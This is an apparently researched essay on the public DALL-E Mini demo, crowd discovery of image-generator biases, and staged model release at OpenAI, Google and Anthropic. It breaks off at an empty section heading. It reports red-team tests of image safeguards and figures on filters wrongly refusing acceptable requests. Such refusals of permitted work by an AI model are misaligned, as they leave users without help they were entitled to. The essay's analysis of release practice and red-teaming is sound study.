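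Kamali and colleagues report a gain of 9 percentage points from a starting accuracy of 72%, but this is probably too high. Their regression figures show that accuracy rose from 72% to 73% in one half of the group and from 68% to 78% in the other. The 9 points are the difference between those two rises, which is mostly due to one set of pictures being easier. The average rise, about 5.5 points, is a better estimate of the talk's effect. A separate analysis in the paper, which averages over both halves, still shows a clear improvement. The researchers did not test whether it lasted.

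The analysts also reported how often they used generative AI. Before the talk, frequent users were right 72.4% of the time and rare users 68.4%, a gap that could easily be chance with about ten people in each group. Rare users mistook 40.5% of the photographs for fakes, while daily users mistook only 18.5%. Since overall accuracy was similar, the daily users probably missed more of the fakes. In this tiny sample, people who knew the technology well seem to have trusted pictures more, not less as the argument for access predicts.

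None of these researchers tested people before and after letting them play with an image generator, so nobody has shown that play alone teaches people to recognise fakes. The closest substitutes, the game and the practice rounds, produced no reliable improvement.

### What users found that Dayma had not

There is better evidence that a crowd discovers things about a model. Dayma's test prompts were tame, such as "snowy mountain". Users asked for an octopus assembling Ikea furniture, and the model drew it. Dayma told Rao that without the broader audience he might not have noticed that his model could do such things. Science Focus reported that some users got around the model's trouble with faces by writing long prompts that gave the size and position of each part. When Al-Sibai asked Dayma about "Crungus", a monster that the model drew although nobody seemed to have invented it, he hadn't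 heard of it.

ZME Science reported that Fernando Marés, a Brazilian screenwriter, ran the demo without typing anything and kept getting pictures of women in saris. To rule out coincidence, he and some friends repeated the test for about ten hours, and a large number of the 5,000 pictures they generated showed the same thing. For Gizmodo's *DALL-E Mini Is Obsessed With Women in Saris*, a reporter then tried ten blank prompts, and every grid contained at least one such woman. If fewer than about 14% of the model's blank-prompt pictures had shown one, the chance of all ten grids including one would have been less than 5%.

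Dayma didn't know the cause, but suggested that the training data might contain many pictures of women in saris with short captions. Michael Cook, an AI researcher in London, thought that someone preparing the data might have removed captions that weren't in English, leaving pictures of Indian women with no text. The model would then have learned to associate an empty caption, and therefore a blank prompt, with a woman in a sari. Neither explanation has been confirmed.

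Arithmetic favours the crowd when a fault is hard to hit on. Suppose that one prompt in 100,000 reveals a certain fault. A developer who tries 100 prompts has a 0.1% chance of finding it. If 200,000 visitors try one prompt each, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^200,000 ≈ 86%

The formula assumes that visitors choose their prompts independently, but they copied each other's jokes, so 200,000 visitors tried far fewer than 200,000 different ideas. The formula also counts a fault as found even if the person who sees it doesn't report it.

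Users who look for faults can find many quickly. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WeAudit*, asked 45 students at an American university to look for harmful biases in Stable Diffusion. After a ten-minute introduction, the students spent 40 minutes with a tool that could show the pictures for two prompts side by side. They filed 164 reports, about three quarters of which compared prompts. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the pictures for "Pakistani people" until comparing them with those for "Indian people", which were of much better quality.

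The students weren't much like DALL-E Mini's visitors, since they had instructions, examples of known biases and a form to fill in. They also concentrated on familiar problems. Of the 205 labels they used for the groups affected, 37% were about race and 32% about gender, and nobody filed a report that combined disability with education. Deng and colleagues say the students found previously undetected biases, but the researchers didn't have experts search the same model for comparison, so the study can't show how much the students found that professionals would have missed.

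Comparing several generators can reveal more than studying one. *MIRAGE* (Maldaner, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a small trial of another tool, in which five people looked at pictures from one model and then from four. One participant entered a prompt for an intern working in Pittsburgh and at first noticed only that everyone was outdoors. With all four models on the screen, the participant saw that darker-skinned workers wore construction clothes while lighter-skinned ones wore office clothes and carried keyboards. This kind of comparison needs models that outsiders can run. Maldaner and colleagues write that companies are often reluctant to allow it because they fear helping competitors and provoking a public backlash.

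Searching for faults may also teach the people who do it. Four months after the sessions with Stable Diffusion, 17 of the 45 students answered a follow-up survey, and 15 said the exercise had changed their awareness of how AI could cause harm. About half said they had since looked for biases in AI systems they used. This is some evidence that the lesson lasts, but the students had been taught what to look for, and the 28 who didn't respond may have forgotten it. Self-reported awareness is also a weak test. In the browser-extension study of chatbot warnings, nearly everyone said they were more aware, but their behaviour barely changed.

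### From a find to a repair

Posting a model's fault on Twitter as a joke does not fix it. To get it fixed, the person who found it first has to describe it in a way a developer can use. Before Deng and colleagues built their tool, they watched 11 adults of various ages test an image generator. All of them struggled to say which part of a picture was harmful and why, even when they sensed something was wrong. On the tool's reporting form, users therefore describe what they saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the picture would look like without the problem.

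Someone then has to check the report. A majority vote is risky, because a stereotype may be obvious only to the people it is about. The researchers had 84 paid crowdworkers check the students' reports, and on average about 80% of them understood why the student saw a harm. In a few cases most of the crowdworkers didn't understand, although every member of the research team did. The researchers suspect that those reports came from students whose own group had few members among the crowdworkers.

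Finally, somebody needs the time, the authority and the technical means to change the model. Dayma had the authority, and he told NPR that feedback from the AI community had made the model "better, and better, and better". But the demo had no button for reporting a picture, and once it went viral he had little time. Its many users could have helped him find faults, but they also overloaded the servers, and he told Al-Sibai that he had put his new model on hold to deal with that.

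Some faults have no obvious fix. When given a blank prompt, DALL-E Mini produced images of women in saris. Dayma could have made the demo refuse blank prompts, but that would not have corrected whatever was wrong with the data.

A company has more staff than Dayma had, but it also decides which reports they work on. Deng and colleagues showed the students' reports to ten people who test generative AI in industry. Several said they would prioritize faults that surprised other users, and one explained that these were likely to spread on Twitter and reach the press. A company that works this way will fix the faults that embarrass it, which may not be the ones that hurt people most. The researchers admit that tools like theirs "firmly place the choice to take action with practitioners".

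Publishing the weights and code also lets outsiders try to repair the model themselves, though few had the computing power to retrain DALL-E Mega.

### Who gets the pictures and who controls them

Dayma told Rao that free access "lets people benefit equally from the same technology", whereas DALL-E 2 was for people who could pay or whom OpenAI had selected. He told NPR that small businesses had used his tool to make graphics when they couldn't afford a designer. Nobody seems to have counted these businesses, and the tool's small, blurry pictures can't have suited many purposes. Designers lose no work when the tool is used by businesses that could never have hired them, but they do once the pictures are good enough to replace work that other businesses would have paid for.

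The best-documented benefit is fun. Dayma thought that making funny memes had "a big value", and 200,000 people a day evidently enjoyed doing so. They needed only a web browser, while Stable Diffusion required an expensive computer. Google at first supplied the computers behind DALL-E Mini's page. Dayma told Science Focus that he wanted to keep the tool free but also have it cover its costs.

The claim about power is harder to defend because most visitors' access depended on one developer, one host and a large company's goodwill. Publishing the weights spread control more widely, but only over a weak model, and OpenAI and Google still decided who could use the strong ones.

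Dayma argued more specifically that restricting a big model makes deepfakes more dangerous. When few people have access, he told Rao, "only a few people are able to create it and control it". He didn't elaborate, but he presumably meant that the public won't suspect a fake if it has never seen the technology, and can't make one to show how easy it is.

Broad access would also mean more fakes, and their harm could outweigh the benefit of greater public awareness. If harm depends on the number of fakes multiplied by how strongly each one influences people, then ten times as many fakes do more harm unless each has a tenth or less of its former influence. In an experiment, Clark and Lewandowsky showed people a fake bribery confession and found that telling them deepfakes exist removed about 58% of the video's effect on their judgement of guilt. If general awareness had the same effect, it would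 offset roughly 2.4 times as many fakes, but not ten times as many.

Public familiarity with the technology doesn't protect a woman from a sexual fake, because the picture can degrade her even if nobody believes it is real. She is better off if fewer people can make such pictures. Dayma's argument is stronger for political fakes, especially if the few with access include a government or party that wants to use such fakes.

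### People who never typed a prompt

Even if the demo greatly benefited its visitors, who chose to use it, the people in the pictures had not agreed to be depicted. A visitor who typed a celebrity's name risked damaging that person's reputation, and the all-white, all-male grids harmed everyone in the groups they stereotyped.

Most of what people could learn from DALL-E Mini didn't require prompts about real people. A user can enter "nurse" and see the stereotype in the images without naming anyone, and the stereotyped group benefits if a developer then corrects it. Satire does involve real people, but satire of public figures has never needed their consent. Dayma could have blocked prompts for sexual or degrading pictures of real people and kept nearly all of the demo's educational value. The possible harm to real people is therefore a better reason to filter the demo than to close it. It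 is a stronger reason not to publish the weights, because anyone who has them can run the model without the filter.

The people whose pictures Dayma's team used as training data didn't choose to take part either. Epstein counted them among those with a stake in the results. But the team had already trained the model on their work, and limiting who could use the model wouldn't have changed that.

Another complaint is that public access turns users into unpaid testers. Marés and his friends spent ten hours documenting a fault in someone else's product. The students in the Stable Diffusion study tried an average of five sets of prompts for each report they filed, and some who filed few reports produced unusually valuable ones. One of the industry testers thought paying only for finished reports would be unfair, but recognized that paying for time would reward people who only pretended to search.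 Another suggested bonuses for investigating neglected kinds of harm. Twitter had tried something similar in 2021, with a public contest to find biases in its image-cropping software.

The complaint has less force against Dayma than against a large company. Most of his users were having fun, he charged them nothing, and he gave the model away. The complaint would be fair against a business that skipped its own tests because it expected the public to do them for free. People who search for offensive pictures have to look at them, which is a reason to protect testers as well as pay them. Deng and colleagues ran their main study with students partly to avoid putting this burden on marginalised communities at an early stage.

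A limited preview might also have found the same faults. According to Pradeep, the outside experts whom OpenAI invited to test DALL-E 2 noticed much the same stereotypes that journalists later found in DALL-E Mini. If a stereotype appears in half of all pictures of people, a handful of testers will see it within minutes, and 45 students produced more reports in less than an hour than Dayma could have dealt with that summer.

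The advantage of a crowd is that somebody in it will think to try strange things. The women in saris turned up in every grid that Gizmodo's reporter generated from a blank prompt. Any invited tester could have found them in a minute by pressing the button without typing, but the person who thought to do it was a screenwriter with free time. A company can improve its odds of finding such quirks by inviting people with very different lives and habits, and by letting them play with the model as well as work through a checklist. But even a preview with well-chosen testers gives small businesses no graphics, and everyone outside it has to learn about the model from other people's pictures.

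## How labs release models in stages or to selected users

OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in stages, starting with a limited preview for a small group of selected people, then admitting people from a waiting list, and finally opening it to everyone. Dayma opened his demo to everyone from the start, and much of the criticism of him was about that. But a staged release protects the public only if the developer can see what early users do, can still change the model, and is willing to delay the next stage.

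### Six levels of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to an AI system, which differ mainly in how much control the developer keeps. The levels are drawn from releases between 2018 and 2022. Irene Solaiman worked on the release of GPT-2 at OpenAI, later moved to Hugging Face, and was one of the ten writers of DALL-E Mini's model card.

| Level | What outsiders get | What the developer can monitor | What the developer can change or withdraw |
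|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Whatever the developer publishes about the model, if anything | Its own staff's use | Everything |
| Gradual or staged | A smaller version, or access after a wait | Each stage before the next begins | The timing and terms of later stages |
| Hosted | A web page or chat bot that takes prompts | Prompts and outputs | Filters, user accounts and the model itself |
| Cloud-based (API) | A connection for their own software, sometimes with further training | Requests from each customer | The same, plus how many requests a customer may send |
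| Downloadable | The weights | Almost nothing | Future versions and their licence |
| Fully open | Weights, code, training data and documentation | Almost nothing | Future versions and their licence |

Solaiman classifies each system by how its developer first released it. Google's Imagen was fully closed. DALL-E 2 was hosted, then moved seven months later to an API, which lets other companies' programs use a model. Stable Diffusion was a staged release because Stability AI offered a hosted version before publishing the weights. The stage ended early when someone leaked the weights after 12 days.

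DALL-E Mini fits two levels of release because its demo was hosted, while its published weights, code and training reports put the model itself at or near the fully open end.

The scale mixes one level that describes a schedule, "staged", with five that describe what people can do with a model at a given moment. Solaiman treats the choice between selected users and the general public as a separate decision, which a developer can make at the hosted, API or downloadable level. The DALL-E Mini demo and the DALL-E 2 preview were both hosted, but OpenAI differed from Dayma in whom it let in, what it blocked and how closely it monitored use.

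Developers lose the most control when they move from API access to downloadable models. When the public pointed out the risks of Galactica, a language model from Meta, the company took its demo down within three days. Once the weights are public, the licence is the developer's only remaining control. Stable Diffusion's licence prohibits certain uses, unlike DALL-E Mini's, but Solaiman notes that such terms are hard to enforce when the developer can't see how people use the model.

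Limiting access to selected users doesn't reliably keep others out either, because those users can share a password or let a friend use their screen. Solaiman still thinks selection is worthwhile because it makes sharing the model harder.

### Staged release step by step

In a staged release, the developer chooses the first users, sets rules for them, watches what they do, fixes faults, and decides whether to let in more people. The developer can repeat this cycle many times, and each step requires different evidence.

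The first users should be few enough for staff to follow what they do, but varied enough to find unexpected faults. A small group is unlikely to reveal deliberate misuse. If one person in 1,000 would abuse a generator, a random group of 200 has only an 18% chance of including one, and a group chosen for trustworthiness has an even smaller chance.

The rules for users should cover whatever internal tests have shown to be dangerous. They can also keep risky material from spreading, for example by forbidding users to post realistic faces while the developer is still studying such images.

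To learn from a release stage, the developer needs to know how many pictures people made, how many broke the rules, and how many of those the detection software missed. The last number is the hardest to get. Reviewers can estimate it by checking a random sample of the pictures that the software passed. If they find no violations in *n* pictures, they can be 95% confident that the true violation rate among passed pictures is below about 3/*n*. Showing that fewer than one in 5,000 breaks the rules therefore takes a sample of about 15,000 pictures with no violations.

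A repair calls for the same test before and after the change, including a count of harmless requests that the system now refuses.

Staged release most often goes wrong when the developer decides whether to widen access. Suppose a developer finds that 0.1% of pictures break its rules. If it had promised beforehand to continue only below 0.05%, it would have to stop and fix the model. Without such a promise, it could call 0.1%, or even 0.3%, encouraging. The developer also needs to say in advance what result would make it reduce access, because otherwise the stages only determine how quickly the full release happens.

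A good result at one stage of a release may not carry over to the next, because the new users are less carefully selected and some will have joined specifically to do things the first group would not.

### GPT-2's four sizes

OpenAI's text generator GPT-2 came in four sizes, and the company published the weights of one size at a time. Since it couldn't take back weights that people had downloaded, it used the releases of the smaller models as tests before releasing the larger ones.

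| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI had been withholding the full GPT-2 model but switched in May 2019 to what it called a "staged release". It published the last version on 5 November, the same day Synced published *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019).

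*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that during those nine months OpenAI signed agreements with four research institutions, giving them the larger models or a secure way of sampling from them. Researchers at Cornell measured how credible people found GPT-2's text. A centre at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 on extremist writing and found that it could then produce consistent propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting generated text.

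OpenAI also monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had organised disinformation or hate campaigns. It saw people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but no sign that they were writing code to do so, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage had prompted the discussion, so alarming headlines may have briefly attracted people who might misuse the model. They warned that state-backed groups and other skilled attackers are hard to observe, so the monitoring offered reassurance only about amateurs.

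OpenAI's credibility tests of GPT-2 show how much depends on the comparison a developer chooses. In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group had judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, and said such findings made it more cautious. In November, it said it was more inclined to release the largest model because that model's credibility score, 6.91, was only slightly higher than the 6.72 of a model it had published three months earlier. This comparison is a reasonable way to estimate marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what people can already do. But if a developer always compares a new model with its own last release, each increase in risk can look small even when the total becomes large.

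OpenAI's statements on detection were also hard to reconcile. In August it wrote that a detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate to be useful. The detector it published in November was about 95% accurate. If GPT-2 wrote 100 of 10,000 posts, a detector that was right 95% of the time about both fake and genuine posts would catch 95 of the fakes but also flag 495 genuine posts, so fewer than one in six flagged posts would be fake. OpenAI acknowledged that the detector was not good enough to use alone, but released the model anyway.

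So the August figure was never a condition for release. OpenAI had said only that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could change its plan, without specifying how serious either would have to be. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they had found it difficult to weigh harms against benefits before publication, and called for "principled decision-making frameworks".

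OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 gave others a large set of the model's outputs for training detectors, a model card and a template contract for sharing models with researchers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the delay as a way to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. By November others had released larger language models, but OpenAI kept to its schedule so that the field would have one complete example of staged release to learn from.

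### DALL-E 2 from 200 people to open sign-up

OpenAI kept DALL-E 2's weights private and widened access to a hosted model in stages, so it could reverse any step. The preview began in April 2022 with 200 artists, researchers and trusted users, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022).

*DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) gave the first results on 18 May. Users had made more than 3 million images. OpenAI's system flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images they downloaded or shared publicly as possible violations. Reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images, and OpenAI closed the accounts responsible. Confirmed violations were therefore at most about 0.015% of downloaded or shared images. Even if users had downloaded or shared all 3 million, that would be about 450 images.

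That rate is low, and Dayma published no comparable figure. But it leaves out images that nobody downloaded or shared, and violations the system failed to flag. It also covers only users OpenAI had picked because it trusted them. OpenAI planned to add up to 1,000 people a week from the waiting list, so it would soon have learned more about how less carefully selected users behaved.

OpenAI had asked the first users not to share realistic pictures that included faces, and Jang wrote that it would keep this rule in the next phase. The Decoder reported that OpenAI dropped the rule about a month later, on 21 June.

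The biggest expansion came on 20 July, when OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) announced that the company would invite a million people over the coming weeks. Inviting that many at the earlier rate of 1,000 a week would have taken 19 years. Michigan Public (2022) called the expansion a significant test for the platform and said it was unclear whether DALL-E would ever be fully available to the public.

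OpenAI said that before sending the invitations, it had stopped the service from drawing public figures or accepting uploaded pictures with realistic faces. It said it had also improved its filters for violent, sexual and political content, which the rules prohibited. These are sensible changes, and the restriction on public figures would have stopped most of the celebrity jokes that made DALL-E Mini famous.

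On 28 September, OpenAI dropped the waiting list, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022). By then, 1.5 million people were making 2 million images a day. If the violation rate from May had still applied, and users had shared or downloaded every image, reviewers would have confirmed up to 300 violations a day. OpenAI said lessons from real use had made the wider release possible, but neither its July announcement nor its September one gave a new rate, so nobody outside the company could tell whether the real number was higher or lower.

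On 3 November 2022, OpenAI began letting developers build DALL·E into their own products (*DALL·E API now available in public beta*, 2022). The full release took about seven months.

### How OpenAI tried to make the pictures more diverse

Before the preview began, OpenAI had addressed the bias that came from filtering its training pictures. It found that a model trained on the filtered pictures drew almost only men for "a ceo". The filters had removed 14% of the captions containing "woman" but only 6% of those containing "man", possibly because the original pictures showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men.

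OpenAI corrected for this by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. Suppose a data set has equal numbers of cats and dogs, and a filter removes half the cats and three quarters of the dogs. Counting every remaining dog twice restores the balance. For real pictures, OpenAI trained a classifier to estimate whether each picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered data, and used the ratio as its weight:

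weight = P(unfiltered | picture) / P(filtered | picture)

A picture with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered data gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. With these weights, the changes in how often "man" and "woman" appeared shrank to about 1% in either direction. This undid only the bias that the filter had added, so the bias in the original pictures remained.

During the preview, users flagged biased images, and in July OpenAI introduced a second fix. It applied to prompts, such as "firefighter", that described a person without giving race or gender. OpenAI said the fix worked "at the system level", so it presumably changed how the service handled prompts rather than the model's weights. Everyone who used the hosted generator got the change immediately.

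OpenAI reported that users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change, but it did not report what share of users had said so before. That share can't have been above 8.3%, because 12 times that is 100%. A starting share of 1% would have risen to 12%, and one of 8% to 96%. The figure is therefore better evidence of how uniform the earlier pictures were than of how diverse the later ones became. It also came from OpenAI's own evaluation and measured people's impressions, not the makeup of the pictures.

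Later results suggest the problem was far from solved. In March 2025 OpenAI published tests of DALL-E 3, the successor to DALL-E 2, using prompts that asked for one person without specifying race or gender. White people made up 90% of the results and men made up 86%. For the generator that replaced DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT, the figures were 67% and 79%.

### Imagen and the cost of staying closed

Google kept Imagen closed, which was the surest way to prevent misuse by outsiders because only Google's staff could use the model. Google also did not have to decide which outsiders to trust.

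But a closed model produces no evidence of how the public would use it. A developer may learn a good deal by hiring testers and measuring stereotypes internally, but it won't see the odd prompts that only a crowd would think of, so its reasons for caution can last indefinitely. Outsiders have to rely on whatever pictures the developer publishes. Solaiman points out that a developer can choose samples of only animals or human silhouettes, which don't show how the model depicts people.

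Announcing a closed model can also increase interest in similar ones. OpenAI warned in its document on DALL-E 2's risks that even a harmless preview could "motivate various actors to increase their investment" in similar technology, according to a news article in the AI Incident Database. Imagen's announcement also sent people to Dayma's page. A developer can avoid this only by keeping quiet about its model, but then nobody outside can prepare for it.

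### Image generation in ChatGPT

On 25 March 2025, OpenAI released a much stronger image generator inside ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) says it could make photorealistic pictures, transform uploaded pictures and write legible text. It reached the public far faster than DALL-E 2 had. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's image generation explodes with 700M creations in first week*, more than 130 million people made over 700 million images in about a week, and free users already had limited access.

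By then, OpenAI had moved most of its safety testing to before the launch. It had outside testers try to get the system to produce forbidden pictures, and turned thousands of their conversations into an automatic test. OpenAI then measured how often the system avoided producing forbidden content and how often it allowed acceptable requests.

The results show that a stricter filter also refuses more acceptable requests. With only its checks on prompts and finished pictures, the system failed to prevent forbidden content in 4.5% of the testers' cases and wrongly refused 5.9% of the acceptable ones. When the chat model could refuse requests too, failures fell to 2.9% but wrongful refusals rose to 14.4%. On prompts meant to reflect real use across the safety categories, the full system wrongly refused less than 1% but let through 6.8%. That failure rate is higher than on the testers' deliberate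 attacks, so a system that handles such attacks well may still have trouble in ordinary use.

The new rules were also looser. In 2022 OpenAI had tried to block all pictures of public figures. It now allowed pictures of adult public figures unless they were, for example, erotic or hateful, and any public figure could ask OpenAI to stop generating pictures of them. Users could also generate hateful symbols in an educational or neutral context. But some rules were strict. Users could not edit photographs of children, and the system blocked requests to imitate the style of a living artist.

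In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on how its models behave, wrote that OpenAI was moving from blanket refusals to preventing real-world harm. Staff kept asking whether better memes were worth the risk that someone would use them to hurt people. She thought they were undervaluing small everyday pleasures and overlooking good uses that never happen because a company fears the worst. She also considered some refusals insulting. The earlier model had refused to make a person's eyes "look more Asian", which implied that there was something offensive about looking Asian.

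That is close to Dayma's defence of funny pictures, though OpenAI had layers of filters that he lacked. The arrangement for public figures is the least convincing part, because they have to know that the list exists and ask to be on it, possibly after the damage is done. Jang said OpenAI used the list because it didn't want to decide who was important enough to deserve protection. But OpenAI could have protected everyone by requiring permission first, though that would have prevented a lot of satire.

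Jang expected some people to say that OpenAI was lowering its safety standards, and thought this unfair to the team's research. The Decoder suggested that OpenAI may also have been under pressure from competitors such as xAI, which restricted image generation less. Both explanations could be true, since three years of experience had given OpenAI better filters and looser rules made the product more attractive.

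OpenAI still releases some tools in stages. Its *Sora 2 System Card* describes how the company began by limiting invitations to its video generator and restricting uploads of realistic pictures of people.

### The safeguards of 2026

Dayma's excuse that nobody could mistake the pictures for photographs no longer works, because current image generators are so realistic. OpenAI's *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (21 April 2026) says that without safeguards the model could make more convincing political and sexual deepfakes.

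Software first checks the prompt and can refuse it. A second model, trained to apply OpenAI's content rules, checks the text and any uploaded pictures before generation begins, then checks the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI also adds a record of the picture's origin to the file and an invisible watermark to the picture itself.

OpenAI tested the checks with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, first with the standard model and then with a "thinking" mode that reasons about a request before drawing.

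| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Forbidden pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by at least one check | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Safe results overall | 99.1% | 99.2% |

In thinking mode, the checks missed a larger share of the forbidden pictures, but the model made fewer of them because it often turned a bad request into a harmless picture. The two modes were therefore equally safe overall. In standard mode, checking pictures alone would have caught 87.3% of the forbidden ones, and checking prompts caught another 8.8%.

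In standard mode, 27 of the 3,112 attempts got through. That failure rate, below 1%, is impressive for prompts written to cause failures, but a persistent user can try many times. If each attempt independently had that same chance, someone who made 100 would have a 58% chance of getting at least one forbidden picture. OpenAI can suspend accounts that keep trying, but only because it hosts the model.

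The tests also found a danger that nobody raised about DALL-E Mini. OpenAI asked the generator for pictures, such as infographics, that could help a beginner make dangerous biological substances. A bioweapons expert judged that a few were accurate enough that they might be useful. In response, OpenAI treated the generator as if it had high capability in biology and blocked such pictures before releasing it.

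Even very rare failures matter when a tool is widely used. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (4 November 2026) says that people create 4 billion images a week with its tools. If one in a million were harmful and got past the checks, that would be 4,000 harmful images a week.

### Mythos for a few, Fable for everyone

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model was so good at finding security weaknesses. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the company gave cybersecurity professionals access through Project Glasswing so that they could strengthen their defences first.

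This is a stronger reason for selecting users than OpenAI had with DALL-E 2. Early users of an image generator can report bad pictures, but they can't stop the public from being fooled by fakes. A security team with early access can find and fix a flaw before attackers get the same tool, so the delay does some good even if the model never changes.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and a related model, Claude Mythos 5, to the partners who already had the preview. Fable blocks answers in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers most of those requests instead. Anthropic said at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable.

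Anthropic admitted that the filters might block harmless questions at first. A student with a biology question could get an answer from the weaker model, while a vetted partner got one from the stronger model. Keeping the model on company servers also made the release quick to reverse, and Fable was off the market for a week that June.

Anthropic's product manager Dianne Na Penn told Nolan that the company chose the wider release because it felt "more confident with our safety guardrails in place". The company had tested its filters extensively against attempts to get around them, but Penn did not say what result would have kept Fable from the public.

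### Who gets in first

Selection tends to favour people the company already knows. A teacher unknown to the company had little chance of being among DALL-E 2's first 200 users, but might have noticed things an artist missed. Solaiman objects that large companies, mostly in Western countries, make decisions that affect people everywhere, and that the people most affected by AI rarely work at those companies.

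A company can hold people to its rules more easily if it knows who they are, but checking strangers takes time. Solaiman and colleagues describe extensive negotiations with each of GPT-2's research partners, and suggest vetting people once and then giving them access to several models. For an image generator, a company could choose some early users at random from its waiting list. OpenAI offered artists who needed financial help subsidised access to the beta, but this did not give them a say in the preview.

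A more serious complaint from outside researchers is that hosted access lets them enter "CEO" and count the men in the resulting images, but not inspect the training data or find out why a blank prompt produces women in saris. An API lets them run larger tests, but they need the weights to examine the model itself. The usual reply is that every additional copy increases the risk of a leak. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, but say that private sharing shouldn't put researchers with little computing power at too great a disadvantage.

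Researchers given early access to a model may hesitate to criticise the company that can take it away. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose the early users, so that an auditor could publish embarrassing results without fear of losing access. The people who tested DALL-E Mini in June 2022 didn't need this protection, because Dayma couldn't have kept them out without closing the page to everyone. Dand and the reporters at Futurism published whatever they found. This freedom to criticise is the greatest strength of open access, though a company could get much of the same benefit by letting independent testers in and giving up its power to remove them.

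### When caution suits the schedule

When OpenAI invited a million people to use DALL-E 2 in July 2022, it also announced prices. Users got 50 free credits in their first month and 15 a month after that, and could buy 115 more for $15. OpenAI had used the preview both to make the generator safer and to prepare it for sale, and outsiders can't tell which of the two determined the release date. The same is true of Fable, which Anthropic released just over a week after confidentially filing to go public.

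OpenAI let selected companies use GPT-3 commercially while scholars were still examining it for bias. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told the reporter whose article is in the AI Incident Database that the commercial use and the research had happened "in parallel" and that "maybe that should change for future models". DALL-E 2's preview was an improvement because it began without paying customers.

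A precaution can be useful, and a warning true, even when a company has a commercial motive for it. Income from users also pays for reviewers and filters, which Dayma could hardly afford. But a company can describe almost any launch date as careful, either by calling a delay responsible or by saying its safeguards are ready.

A company could make the claim testable by publishing its target before the results. In OpenAI's tests of Images 2.0, its checks caught 96.1% of forbidden pictures in standard mode and 87.5% in thinking mode. Only standard mode would have met a target of catching 95% of forbidden pictures, but both modes would have met a target of making 99% of all results safe. Either target is defensible, but a company that chooses after seeing the results can pick the one it has met.

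## What restriction achieves when others can copy a model

A company that keeps a model on its own servers controls when the public gets it, but can't stop others from building a similar one. While OpenAI was admitting the first users to DALL-E 2, other developers were working on generators they meant to give to everyone. OpenAI's caution could therefore delay the spread of realistic image generators but not prevent it, and the delay helped only if somebody could use the time.

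### How a demonstration helps the next builder

Trey Herr, who directed the Atlantic Council's cyber statecraft initiative, told TIME that DALL-E Mini was an example of the "copycat effect". Defence analysts use the term for when rival armed forces take ideas from each other's research. A country that sees a new weapon work learns that someone can build it, even if it learns nothing about how. Herr said that knowing what DALL-E could do "significantly reduces the uncertainty" for anyone with the money and skill to try building a similar model.

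A would-be builder has reason to go ahead if the chance of success *p*, times the value of success *V*, is greater than the cost *C*:

*p* × *V* > *C*

Suppose a working generator would be worth $100,000 to a small company, and an attempt to build one costs $30,000. If the company thinks it has a 20% chance of success, the expected value is only $20,000, so the attempt isn't worth making. A public demonstration might raise its estimate to 60%, and the expected value to $60,000. The company then goes ahead, although nobody has given it any code. A paper helps even more, because the company can also learn from it which methods work, which lowers the cost.

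OpenAI's pictures made Dayma want to build a generator, and he has said he couldn't have done it without OpenAI's paper. He also needed things that OpenAI's announcement didn't supply. Dayma, Patil and Cuenca credit open-source code and models that other people had already trained, and Google lent the computers.

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* uses the term "diffusion cascade" for the way tools, data and smaller models spread first and make it easier to reproduce a large model that a lab has withheld. Rethink Priorities studied nine language models of the same type as OpenAI's GPT-3 and concluded that publicity about GPT-3's abilities had sped up the development of the others most, followed by donated computing power and open-source tools. Dayma benefited from all of these when he built DALL-E Mini.

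Announcing a model while withholding it is a partial release, because the lab keeps the weights but reveals that the model works. If it also publishes a paper, it reveals much of the method. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, go further, arguing that publishing the training details "totally annuls" any other effort to limit access. That is too strong, because copying takes time and the safeguards on the original model still work. Casper and colleagues themselves knew of no clear case in which someone had got DALL-E 2 to produce particularly offensive pictures.

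Rethink Priorities guessed that if OpenAI hadn't published its work on GPT-3, another developer would have taken about six months to discover something equivalent, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. It also estimated that OpenAI had held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind had held back the paper on its model Gopher for nine. It thought both delays had probably slowed copying significantly, but didn't estimate by how much.

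### How long the copies took

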